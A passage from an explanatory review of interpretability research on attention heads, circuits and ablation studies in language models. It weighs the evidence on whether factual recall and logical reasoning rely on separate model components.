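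To test whether the circuit was sufficient in Gemma-2-9B, the researchers asked about C but fixed every head outside the circuit to its activation from the question about E. With only the circuit's 13 heads working normally, the model's preference for A over D was 94 per cent of its usual size. With no heads working normally, it was −100 per cent, meaning that the model preferred D just as strongly. When they left one family out of the circuit, the figure was −97 per cent without the rule-locating heads, −40 without the rule-moving heads, 17 without the fact-processing heads and −111 without the decision heads. The circuit therefore needs all four families, as one would expect if each uses the results of the one before.

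The test does not show that 13 heads can do the whole task. The two prompts are identical up to the question, so the test preserves whatever the model has already computed from the rules and facts. It also does not restrict the MLPs.

Most of the circuit's computation seems to happen after the question appears. This differs from the iGSM model, which computed dependencies before the question appeared, and from three-layer transformers that the researchers trained on their own logic problems. Those transformers solved nearly all the problems, but their components had less clearly separated roles. Gemma-2-27B has the same four families of heads, but some of its fact-processing heads affect the answer directly rather than through the decision heads. It also has heads that respond to whether a rule contains "and" or "or".

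### More rules and longer proofs

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) extended this research to 11 logical rules and four models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A prompt might state that A is true and B is false, define C as "not A or not B" and ask for the value of C. The model has to answer immediately, even when the deduction takes two steps.

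In all four models, the facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order held whether the facts or the expression came first in the prompt. Part of it is inevitable, because the model produces its answer at the question's last token, and in the final layer no other position can affect the answer.

Chen and colleagues sorted heads into three groups by what they attend to. Splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas between parts of the prompt. Transmission heads gather the information in each part at its last token. Fact-retrieval heads, in middle and late layers, attend back to the words "True" and "False". The researchers then ablated heads from each group and measured the change in the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. These are the results for Qwen3-14B with the facts first:

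| Heads ablated | 8 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-retrieval | −0.24 | −0.74 |
| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.39 |
| Random heads from none of the groups | +0.02 | +0.04 |

The evidence for the three groups of heads is good in the Qwen3 models but not in Llama or Mistral. In Llama, ablating 8 heads did about as much damage as ablating 64, whichever group they came from. In Mistral, ablating random heads also hurt performance. The study included only pairs of prompts for which the model got both answers right. In Llama and Mistral, 35 to 40 per cent of pairs qualified, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, so some of the answers analysed may have been lucky guesses.

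In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied longer proofs that models write out in a fixed symbolic format. For example, if L is true and Rule 1 is "if L then B", the model writes that Rule 1 applied to L gives B, adds B to its list of known facts and continues. Each step involves three decisions: which known fact to use, whether to add another fact or stop, and which rule to apply. The researchers chose to study these decisions because the models were least confident about them.

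The researchers tested five models with 4 to 30 billion weights. For each decision, they patched about 3 per cent of the heads, or 30 of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. Patching them restored nearly all of the difference between the two prompts for choosing facts and rules, and roughly 60 to 85 per cent of it for deciding when to stop. In Llama, a single head restored over 30 per cent of the difference for choosing a rule. The heads that read facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers. Most of them had much less effect, probably because many heads read the same information.

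Removing the heads most important to all three decisions, again about 3 per cent of all heads, reduced accuracy on individual steps to nearly zero in every model. Removing random heads did far less damage. Without the important heads, Microsoft's phi-4 still produced well-formed proofs and kept its list of known facts up to date, but its conclusions no longer followed. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell less but still noticeably, so the heads are not used only for deduction.

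A complete account of the procedure would also have to explain how the model searches for a proof. The solved examples in the prompt use the known facts in a particular order, and Nguyen and colleagues looked for attention heads that make the model follow that order. They found some, but these heads had weaker and less consistent effects than the heads for single decisions.

### How much do the circuits explain?

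| Study | Models and prompts | What the circuit explains |
|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Six-layer transformer trained on the task; trees with 16 nodes | Close to 100% of performance on paths of up to five steps |
| *A Implies B* | Gemma-2-9B; two rules, one with "or" | 94% of the preference between two possible first letters |
| Chen and colleagues | Four models; 11 rules, one or two steps | Ablation shows that the heads matter in Qwen3, but not whether they suffice |
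| Nguyen and colleagues | Five models; proofs in a fixed sequence of steps | Nearly all of the preference between two facts or two rules, 60–85% for stopping |

These percentages measure different things. Brinkmann and colleagues compare their model with uniform guessing, so their figure covers the whole task. The figures for pretrained models cover only the difference between two nearly identical prompts. They leave out everything the model needs for both, such as understanding what "implies" means or recognising the format of the solved examples. The 94 per cent for Gemma-2-9B therefore does not mean that 13 heads explain 94 per cent of its logical ability.

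The accounts are also less exact when the prompts are more varied. *A Implies B* assigns a specific job to each of 13 heads, but only for two rules in a fixed pattern. Chen and colleagues cover many more rules, but their groups of heads describe where the heads attend more than what they compute. Nguyen and colleagues found similar heads under three styles of prompt, two of them in plain English, but all three styles had the same sequence of steps.

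The small transformer is also the only model whose account correctly predicted when it would need a different method, which was on paths longer than five steps. Researchers have not comparably tested the circuits in pretrained models on errors. Chen and colleagues excluded wrong answers, and *A Implies B* leaves the analysis of errors to future work. Researchers could check whether, when Gemma-2-9B wrongly begins a proof with "B", its fact-processing heads attended to the fact about B, as the circuit in *A Implies B* predicts.

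## Which attention heads fetch information, and which combine it?

Most heads in the logic circuits find a rule or a fact and move it to the position where the model uses it. Researchers have described heads with dozens of other jobs, and Zheng and colleagues sort them into four roles based on models of human problem-solving. Some heads fetch knowledge from the weights, some fetch material from the prompt, some combine what they receive, and some prepare the output. The scheme is useful, but many heads are hard to place in it because a head that only copies information can still supply one step of an inference.

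### Four roles

| Role | Example | What the head reads | What it writes | Usual depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling knowledge | Memory head | An entity in the prompt, after early MLPs have added related information | A stored fact about the entity | Early to middle layers |
| Recalling knowledge | Negative head | A question with two possible answers, such as yes or no | A bias towards the negative answer | Middle layers |
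| Identifying what matters in the context | Retrieval head | A relevant passage anywhere in the prompt | The next word to copy from it | Middle layers in Llama 2 7B, often the last layers in Qwen2.5-7B |
| Latent reasoning | Function-vector head | Solved examples in the prompt | A representation of the task they illustrate | Middle layers |
| Preparing the output | Amplification head | A signal for the right option in a multiple-choice question | A stronger version of that signal | Late layers |

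Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question has worked out that the answer is "Austin" and has to give the letter of that option. A content gatherer head copies "Austin" to the last token. A correct letter head then compares this text with the text of each option and picks out the matching letter, say B. Finally, an amplification head raises the score of B. Zheng and colleagues count only the correct letter head's step as latent reasoning.

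The order of the roles roughly follows the order of the layers, but in this example the model gathers information from the prompt again at a fairly late stage.

### Induction heads

The two-layer circuit that continues A B C A B with C contains an induction head, probably the best-studied type of attention head. Its simplest task is to continue "A B … A" with B. An earlier head stores at B's position the information that A came before it, so at the second A the induction head can attend to B and raise B's logit.

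Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. When a token reappears, an induction head must attend to the token that followed it last time and make that token more likely to come next. Because the sequence is random, the model can't have learned from its training data which token comes next.

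They named induction heads after inductive reasoning, since the head in effect infers that what followed A before will follow it again. This rule works for any A and B, which is one reason to count it as reasoning, and Zheng and colleagues list induction heads under reasoning. For the literal pattern, though, copying seems the better description, because the answer is already in the prompt and the head passes it on unchanged. But Olsson and colleagues also observed induction heads completing more abstract patterns, in which the earlier pair only resembles the current one. This comes closer to reasoning, because the model must recognise which similarities matter.

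It is less certain how much induction heads explain in large models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads form at the same early point when models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models with MLPs, the evidence was mainly that the two changes happen at the same time.

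*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some causal evidence for newer models. Researchers removed all induction heads from models that had to learn artificial token sequences from the prompt. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

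### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that can copy from anywhere in a long text. They hid a sentence, called the needle, in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model a question it could answer only from the needle. In one test, the needle was a recommendation for San Francisco: wait for sunny weather, go to Dolores Park and eat a sandwich there.

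Each time the model wrote a token from the needle, they checked which position each head attended to most. A head received credit if that position lay in the needle and held the same token that the model was writing. Its score for the test was then:

retrieval score = number of needle tokens credited to the head / number of tokens in the needle

A head credited with 9 of a needle's 10 tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests and called it a retrieval head if the average was above 0.1.

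Only 3 to 6 per cent of heads qualified in each of the models Wu and colleagues tested, which came from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families. Between 45 and 73 per cent of heads scored zero. Further-trained versions of a model mostly used the same heads as the original, with score correlations of 0.84 to 0.91, so the heads must already form in pretraining. Scores in different families were almost uncorrelated. They attribute this to differences in pretraining, but the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there would be little correlation even if two families had learned the same mechanism.

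The score does not separate retrieval heads from induction heads. Once the model has written "eat a", an induction head can attend to "sandwich", the word that followed "eat a" in the needle, and get credit for it. Wu and colleagues still distinguish the two because they think induction heads carry out a form of inference, while retrieval heads only redirect information. Researchers still use essentially the same score, for instance in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026).

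Masking retrieval heads, a form of ablation that stops them from contributing, lowered scores on the needle test more than masking random heads did. A version of Llama 2 7B trained on long texts scored 63.6 per cent with its top 20 retrieval heads masked and 94.7 per cent with 20 random heads masked. With some retrieval heads masked, a model's answer might include the sandwich but leave out the park. With more masked, the model made up an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

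### Do retrieval heads reason?

Wu and colleagues also masked heads in Mistral 7B and tested it on GSM8K and MMLU, with and without written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | No heads masked | 50 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 retrieval heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, written reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
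| MMLU, written reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.2 |

Masking retrieval heads made the model much worse at answering with written reasoning but hardly affected its immediate answers. This contrast means little on GSM8K, because the model got almost nothing right without written steps, so its score could hardly fall. MMLU is a fairer comparison. Masking 50 retrieval heads there lowered the score by 17.5 percentage points with written reasoning but did not lower it when the model answered immediately.

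A model that reasons in writing has to repeatedly retrieve information from the question and its own earlier steps. If it has written that a runner trains three times a week, it must find that number again when it multiplies. It would need retrieval heads for this even if other components did all the inference.

Two solutions that Mistral wrote with 100 retrieval heads masked illustrate the problem. In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model calculated 6 × 1 × 60 = 360 metres, multiplying correctly but using the wrong numbers. In the other question, about the cost of some clothes, it left out the shoes and also calculated 3 × 16.5 as 59.10 instead of 49.50. Losing information from the question seems to have been the main problem, though perhaps not the only one.

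The results for random heads also show that written reasoning is fragile whichever heads are masked. If a model gets each of eight steps right 98 per cent of the time, it completes about 85 per cent of solutions without a mistake. At 90 per cent per step, it completes only 43 per cent. Modest damage to any ability that every step requires can therefore look like a collapse of reasoning.

*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* has the same ambiguity. It uses retrieval heads to explain how training on artificial documents affects performance on three long-context tasks. All three tasks require both retrieval and reasoning, so we can't tell from success on them which of the two the heads contribute to. To find out, researchers would have to measure recall, in-context retrieval and inference separately.

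### Different heads at different moments

A head's average score doesn't show when the head is active, so Lin, Li and colleagues applied the same two conditions to each token separately in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026). In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads retrieved at each step, but 238 did so at least once. Fewer than half of the active heads stayed the same from one token to the next.

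The active heads in Llama-3.1-8B change, but they mostly come from a pool of about 100. Lin and colleagues go further and argue that even a long fixed list misses most of the active heads, which their figures for this model don't support. They measured overlap by dividing the number of heads that were both active and on the list by the number that were either. This fell from 0.35 with a list of the top 20 heads to 0.12 with the top 100. But with 13 active heads and 100 on the list, the overlap could not exceed 0.13 on average, so a value of 0.12 means that the list contained nearly all of the active heads.

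To test whether the heads active at a given moment matter most, the researchers ran the model twice for each token. In the first run they recorded which heads were retrieving, and in the second they masked those heads and generated the token again. This reduced performance on the needle test much more than masking heads from the fixed list or at random, even though the same number were masked on average.

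They repeated the experiment on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. Because the model doesn't simply copy its answer there, they used a different score:

reasoning retrieval score = attention on the supporting facts / attention on the whole context

The calculation leaves out the first token and the most recent ones, which often receive a lot of attention whatever the question. If a head gives half its attention to those tokens, 30 per cent to the supporting facts and 20 per cent to other text, its score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Masking the high-scoring heads at each step again reduced accuracy more than masking heads from a fixed list or random heads.

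This comparison favours the changing set, because the researchers chose those heads after seeing that they were attending to the right passages. A fixed list of the same length will include some heads that are idle at that moment. The result is good evidence that the model gets its facts through whichever heads are attending to them, but it is not evidence that those heads combine the facts, even though Lin and colleagues call them reasoning retrieval heads.

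Choosing heads step by step also has some practical value. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to predict which five heads would be most active, and used those heads to decide which parts of the context Llama-3.1-8B could see. On HotpotQA, its answers scored 55.9 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones, compared with 51.0 when a fixed set of five heads made the selection. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed set did better, scoring 53.9 against 49.9.

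### Retrieval from one language into another

Some heads seem to do more than copy. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) gave models a needle in one language, usually English, and had them answer in another. They looked for heads that attend to the English word while the model writes its translation, and called these retrieval-transition heads.

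In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the top 15 retrieval-transition heads for German were also among the top 15 ordinary retrieval heads. The strongest retrieval-transition heads were mainly in layers 14 to 23, whereas many of the strongest ordinary retrieval heads were in the last three layers.

Masking 25 of these heads cut Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy across four languages on MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, from 60.7 to 6.7 per cent. Masking ordinary retrieval heads lowered it to 38.9 per cent, and masking random heads to 52.0 per cent. When both the question and the answer were in English, masking the 25 heads still cut accuracy from 73.2 to 3.6 per cent, so they matter for more than translation.

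It isn't clear that this is reasoning. Patel and colleagues used another language model to classify the errors Qwen2.5-7B made when they masked some of its heads. On the German questions in MMLU-ProX, a harder, multilingual version of MMLU, 64 per cent of the errors were incoherent text, such as nonsense or repetition, when they masked retrieval-transition heads, compared with 13 per cent when they masked ordinary retrieval heads. A model that can't write coherent German will fail any test of reasoning in German. For English questions on MGSM, only 12 per cent of the errors were incoherent text, and nearly all the rest were failures to retrieve information. Patel and colleagues did not report this analysis for Llama, where accuracy dropped most.

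Patel and colleagues also counted many more heads as retrieval heads than Wu and colleagues did: 203 of the 784 in Qwen2.5-7B. They used a threshold of 0.01 and attributed it to Wu and colleagues, who used 0.1. The lower threshold raises the count but doesn't affect the masking results, which concern only the top 25 heads.

### Finding information by position or by content

Heads also differ in how they find the information they fetch. A positional head attends to particular places in the text, so its attention stays where it was if the tokens are shuffled. A symbolic head attends to particular tokens and follows them when they move. The induction circuit uses an earlier, positional head that always attends to the previous token, and a symbolic one, the induction head, that searches for a match.

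In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer transformers with one head per layer on two tasks that differ in this respect. In the number task, each number gives how many places to go back. For K C M 2 1, the final 1 leads to the 2, which leads to the answer, C. In the letter task, the second letter of a pair leads to an earlier pair that begins with it. For C2 D7 GD KG, the final G leads to GD, whose D leads to D7.

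The letter task required only symbolic heads. In the number task, positional heads carried out the steps, and symbolic heads passed the result on through the remaining layers. One layer copied C to the position of the 2, and a later layer copied it from there to the position of the 1. Each head only fetches something, but together they follow a chain of up to four steps. The circuit that found Tarn and then Melk worked in much the same way. In these models, the facts are combined when one head starts from what another has fetched, rather than by a special head.

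Any head's attention becomes diluted as the text grows. If the right position scores 5 and all others score 0, it receives 88 per cent of the attention among 20 other positions but only 15 per cent among 850. Positional heads have the additional problem that neighbouring positions get increasingly similar scores. Urrutia and colleagues designed a simple positional head and a simple symbolic head, and calculated an upper limit on the gap between each head's two highest scores. For inputs of 100 tokens, the limit was about 0.002 for the positional head and 0.13 for the symbolic one.

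As this predicts, the model trained on the letter task stayed above 90 per cent accuracy on inputs up to 53 times as long as those in training, while the model trained on the number task barely worked on longer inputs. GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed a similar difference on one-step versions of the tasks when answering without written reasoning. With 100 tokens, all three got less than 10 per cent right on the number task and more than 65 per cent on the letter task. The researchers did not inspect these models' heads, and counting back many places may be difficult for other reasons too.

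### How far to trust the labels

Zheng and colleagues took their four stages from research on human cognition and then assigned heads to them, but the heads often fit the stages poorly. A mixed head combines information by adding up what several earlier heads provide, yet they list it under preparing the output. Their latent reasoning group includes truthfulness heads, whose activations correlate with true answers, and vulnerable heads, which make a model easy to mislead. It is unclear from either label whether the head combines information. They also place subject heads, which attend to the subject of a sentence, under context identification in one part of the survey and under recall in another.

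Another difficulty is that the survey pools heads from different models and tasks. To show how the roles cooperate, Zheng and colleagues explain how GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Their account begins with subject heads, which they credit to a separate study, and ends with an amplification head, a type they otherwise describe only in multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that their categories may overlap, and that researchers have rarely tested whether a head found in one model has a counterpart in another, or whether a circuit from one task works on others.

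A single head can also have several functions, so a label such as "retrieval head" describes only what the head did in the test that identified it. About half of the top 50 retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B were also among the top 50 retrieval-transition heads, and removing the heads that guide symbolic proofs made models worse at general knowledge questions.

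## Can recall be disabled without harming reasoning, and the reverse?

To test whether recall and reasoning rely on different parts of a model, researchers need to do more than describe what individual heads do. They can damage some components and see which abilities suffer. If the two abilities are separate, it should be possible to impair either one without impairing the other. One team has reported this result in both directions, but on too few questions to be convincing.

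### Why one-sided damage is weak evidence

This pattern is a double dissociation, a term from research on brain injuries. Some patients have trouble only with language, while others have many problems but normal language. According to *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016), this kind of pattern is a general sign of independent systems.

Half of the pattern, such as damage that harms maths but spares recall, is much weaker evidence than the whole, because one task may be easier to disrupt than the other. Errors accumulate over the steps of a solution. If damage makes every operation fail 10 per cent of the time, a model loses 10 per cent of its right answers to one-step factual questions but about 65 per cent of those to ten-step maths problems. A layer that contributes equally to everything would then look like a reasoning layer. This explanation would no longer work if damage elsewhere harmed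 recall and spared maths.

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, found that removing a single layer can harm maths much more than factual recall. They tested several versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, typically lowered scores on maths problems by 60 to 80 per cent. No layer stood out on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the largest drops were 10 to 30 per cent. They conclude that maths needs specialised layers and recall does not. But a maths solution takes many steps and a trivia answer only one, which could explain the difference, since the drops are close to those in the example above.

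Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found something closer to the other half in OLMo-2 7B. They estimated how sharply the model's prediction error responds to changes in different directions of its MLP weights, averaged over many texts. The average effect is large for directions that matter for many texts and small for those that matter for only a few. They removed the directions with small effects from layers 23 to 25 and compared the model's scores before and after.

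| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Recall of facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit harmed recall but not logical reasoning, and it harmed mathematics even more than recall. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It had apparently kept the method but lost the precise calculation. The two studies together therefore can't establish a double dissociation, because Nepal and colleagues tested mathematical reasoning, which declined along with recall here.

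Some reasoning also depends on recall. A model that can't recall the capital of Texas can't answer the Dallas question, however well it combines facts. A fair test of whether reasoning survives the loss of recall therefore has to supply all the necessary facts in the prompt.

### The most direct test

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, tested in one experiment whether recall and reasoning can each be disabled without harming the other. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, and recorded its activations at the last token of each. They labelled layers, heads and MLP neurons by how their activity differed between the two sets, and disabled the components with each label.

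| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

This is the right design, and the table shows a double dissociation with a random control. But with 30 prompts of each kind, a 15 per cent drop is only four or five questions. Suppose five answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, all five would go the same way one time in 16. The model also kept most of both abilities, so "disabled" is too strong.

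The prompts are a more serious problem. One recall prompt asks for the capital of France. The matching reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The answer is in the prompt, where retrieval heads could find it, and the model could probably recall it anyway. Other reasoning prompts are better, such as puzzles that give Chickasaw sentences with English translations and ask the model to translate new ones. But these are much longer than a question about a capital and full of unfamiliar words, so a component that handles long prompts or unfamiliar words could be mistaken for a reasoning component.

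Fartale and colleagues found that 583 heads, or 74 per cent of the total, consistently distinguished between the two sets of prompts: 239 favoured recall, 219 favoured reasoning and 125 were mixed. They present this as evidence of specialisation. It seems more likely that the sets differ in so many ways that most heads respond to some of the differences.

Their account of where reasoning happens is also inconsistent. In the text, they place recall mainly in layers 0 to 6 and reasoning in layers 17 to 27. But when they kept only the layers labelled the same way each time they analysed a different part of the data, the reasoning layers were 1, 2 and 18, and the 15 recall layers ranged from 3 to 25. Neither list includes layer 23, which Nepal and colleagues found critical for maths in the same model.

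Nepal and colleagues also found that Qwen models can't write coherent text without layer 1. If Fartale and colleagues had removed that whole layer, recall should have collapsed, but it fell by only 3 per cent. They presumably disabled something much smaller, though they don't list the components. There is also no evidence that the result holds for other models. Fartale and colleagues mention Llama 3 and Mistral in their abstract, but they describe experiments only on Qwen and leave the other two for future work.

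### Combining information and preserving it

Two studies from 2026 classified attention heads in other ways. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) divided heads into those that combine information and those that preserve it. They recorded the size of each head's output at every token while a model answered ten GSM8K questions. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information the two sizes at one token carry about the two sizes at the next.

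Some of this information is shared, meaning that either head alone provides it, and some is joint, meaning that only both together do. For example, if what happens next depends on whether the two outputs are equally large, neither size is informative by itself. A head's score is the joint information that persists from one token to the next minus the shared information that does, averaged over its pairings with all other heads. High scores mark composition heads and low scores mark preservation heads.

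The researchers then removed more and more heads, starting with either the strongest composition heads, the strongest preservation heads or random ones. In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy on GSM8K fell most when they removed composition heads first, less with random heads and least with preservation heads. They found the same general trend in Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion weights.

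The random control shows that the score identifies heads that matter for GSM8K, but not that they matter specifically for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the ablation on a recall task, so the same heads might matter just as much for recall. The result for preservation heads also has a simpler explanation. These heads score low because they share information with other heads, which may be able to replace them on any task.

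The double dissociation that Zhang and colleagues mention is in probe results. They trained classifiers to recognise patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and tested them on the same patterns in other words, such as "oil pig pig oil". In the middle layers, the pattern became easier to read from what each layer added to the residual stream, and the identity of the last word became harder. This suggests that these layers represent abstract patterns, but not that they are necessary for one task and unnecessary for another.

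### Content and abstract form

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared heads that respond to a problem's content with heads that respond to its abstract form. In one problem, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where the painting is now. Replacing the painting with a mountain changes only the content, while replacing "north" with "south" changes the relation and the correct answer. They made three changes of each kind to every problem and patched each head's activation from the changed problem into the original. A head counts as content-sensitive if patches from content changes affect the answer score more than patches from relation changes, and as abstraction-sensitive if the reverse is true.

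The researchers set the outputs of increasing numbers of content-sensitive or abstraction-sensitive heads to zero, and compared the effect with that of zeroing random heads, averaged over five draws. They mainly measured how closely the pattern of the model's answers matched that of 142 people. In gemma-4-12b, removing content-sensitive heads reduced the match most, and removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing random heads did. Across 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads also lowered the models' own accuracy more than removing abstraction-sensitive or random heads did.

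Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching, in models and in people. The accuracy results are more relevant to reasoning than how closely models resemble people, because a model can resemble people less by avoiding their mistakes. People got 71 per cent of the problems right. GPT-5.2 got 87 per cent and resembled people less than weaker models did.

However, a content-sensitive head could contribute to either recall or inference. Stating that coffee on a table cools down requires knowledge about coffee, but predicting what happens when someone turns on the stove also requires inference. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that reasoning depends only on heads that ignore content, but it doesn't show whether recall and reasoning use different heads.

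### Transplanting parts of a reasoning model

In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) propose that extra training improves a model's reasoning mainly by changing the output matrices of its attention heads, together called the output projection.

Shao and Wu began with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a version of it that DeepSeek had trained to write long solutions. The original solved two of the 30 problems (6.7 per cent) in AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, and the trained version solved seven (23.3 per cent). When they moved only the trained output projections into the original model, it solved six (20.0 per cent). When they moved either the query, key and value matrices or the MLPs instead, it solved none.

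Ablation tests whether a model needs a component for a task, whereas this transplant tests whether the changes training made to one component are enough to improve another model. A successful transplant is evidence of where training stored an improvement, which may not be where the model reasons. Nepal and colleagues found that the layers most important for maths were the same before and after such training, so the new output projections may only help the model use abilities it already had.

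Transplanting the trained MLPs into the original model made it write repetitive nonsense, probably because they didn't fit the rest of the network. This failure doesn't show that MLPs are unimportant for reasoning. In models with 7 billion weights, even transplanting the output projections brought no notable improvement.

Shao and Wu trained selected parts of larger models on 1,000 worked solutions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

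| Parts trained | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 48.5% |
| Input and output token tables | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Token tables and output projection | 36.7% | 52.0% |
| Token tables and all attention matrices | 30.0% | 52.5% |
| Everything | 36.7% | 59.1% |

Training the output projection was enough for the full improvement on AIME, though not on GPQA. But Shao and Wu did not test training the MLPs or the other attention matrices without the output projection, so training those parts might have worked as well.

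They also ablated parts of Qwen2.5-32B. The model could still hold a sensible conversation when they set the output projections in layers 5 to 30 to zero, but not when they did the same to any of the MLP matrices. They suggest that the output projection is responsible for reasoning and the other parts for conversation. However, they judged the effects mainly from one conversation and did not test whether the damaged model could still reason. Setting the value matrices to zero also left conversation intact, which is expected because either change removes everything that attention adds in those layers.

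### What a convincing test would need

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, provide a good model for such a test, although they did not study factual recall. They used 46 tasks and six open models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated the importance of every MLP neuron from these pairs:

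importance = (activation on one prompt − activation on the other) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the answer score changes with the neuron's activation, so a neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the prompts and affects the answer. The researchers took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative prompts, and measured accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks.

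| Neurons disabled | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Differences in difficulty can't explain this, because accuracy in each domain fell most when its own neurons were disabled, and the models started with similar accuracy in all four. Choosing neurons on one task and testing them on another also rules out effects specific to one set of questions. Some tasks within a domain are very similar, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words, which probably makes the separation look cleaner than it is.

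If reasoning about numbers, objects and people relies on largely different neurons, a model may have no single set of reasoning components to disable. Even within formal reasoning, the edit by Merullo and colleagues harmed arithmetic but not logic. Researchers therefore have good evidence that some abilities are partly separate, but they don't yet have good evidence that this is true of recall and reasoning in general.

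A better test could use three kinds of question with similar wording and one-word answers. The first would ask for the capital of a real state, the second for a capital stated in the prompt, and the third for a capital that the model can find only by combining two invented facts in the prompt. Researchers could choose obscure states and add distractors until the model got about 80 per cent of each kind right. Disabling components that combine facts should then affect only the third kind. If the second kind suffered as well, the components would more likely be retrieving facts from the prompt.

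Such a test would need hundreds of questions of each kind, separate questions for choosing the components, and many random controls from the same layers. It would also need several model families, each with its own controls, since Chen and colleagues found that Mistral's accuracy dropped sharply even when they removed random heads. A negative result would not prove that recall and reasoning are the same process, because the same heads could contribute to both while a single direction in the residual stream distinguishes them.

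## Does a single direction separate reasoning questions from recall questions?

A model's residual stream could represent whether it is answering a reasoning question or a recall question, even if the model uses many of the same components for both. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that separates the two kinds of question in four families of open models. When they pushed activations along this direction, the models usually gave more correct answers. There is good evidence that the direction separates the questions, but much weaker evidence that it controls whether a model reasons.

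Researchers had already found directions in language models' activations for properties such as truth, sentiment and the language of a text, and Hong and colleagues expected to find one for reasoning. They proposed that a model applies general procedures when its activation along this direction is high, but stays in a "memorization mode" and fails on variations of familiar problems when it is low.

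This hypothesis treats recall and memorisation as the same thing, but a model can recall a fact reliably without depending on familiar wording. The researchers found their direction by contrasting reasoning with recall, so they needed separate evidence that it is related to memorisation.

### Six sets of questions

Hong and colleagues compared three sets of reasoning questions with three sets of recall questions:

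| Set | Content | Group |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths problems in English | Reasoning |
| MGSM | School maths problems in ten other languages | Reasoning |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | College-level questions that GPT-4o scored above 0.5 | Reasoning |
| MMLU-Pro, recall part | College-level questions that GPT-4o scored at 0.5 or below | Recall |
| PopQA | Short factual questions about people, places and things | Recall |
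| C-Eval, humanities part | Chinese exam questions | Recall |

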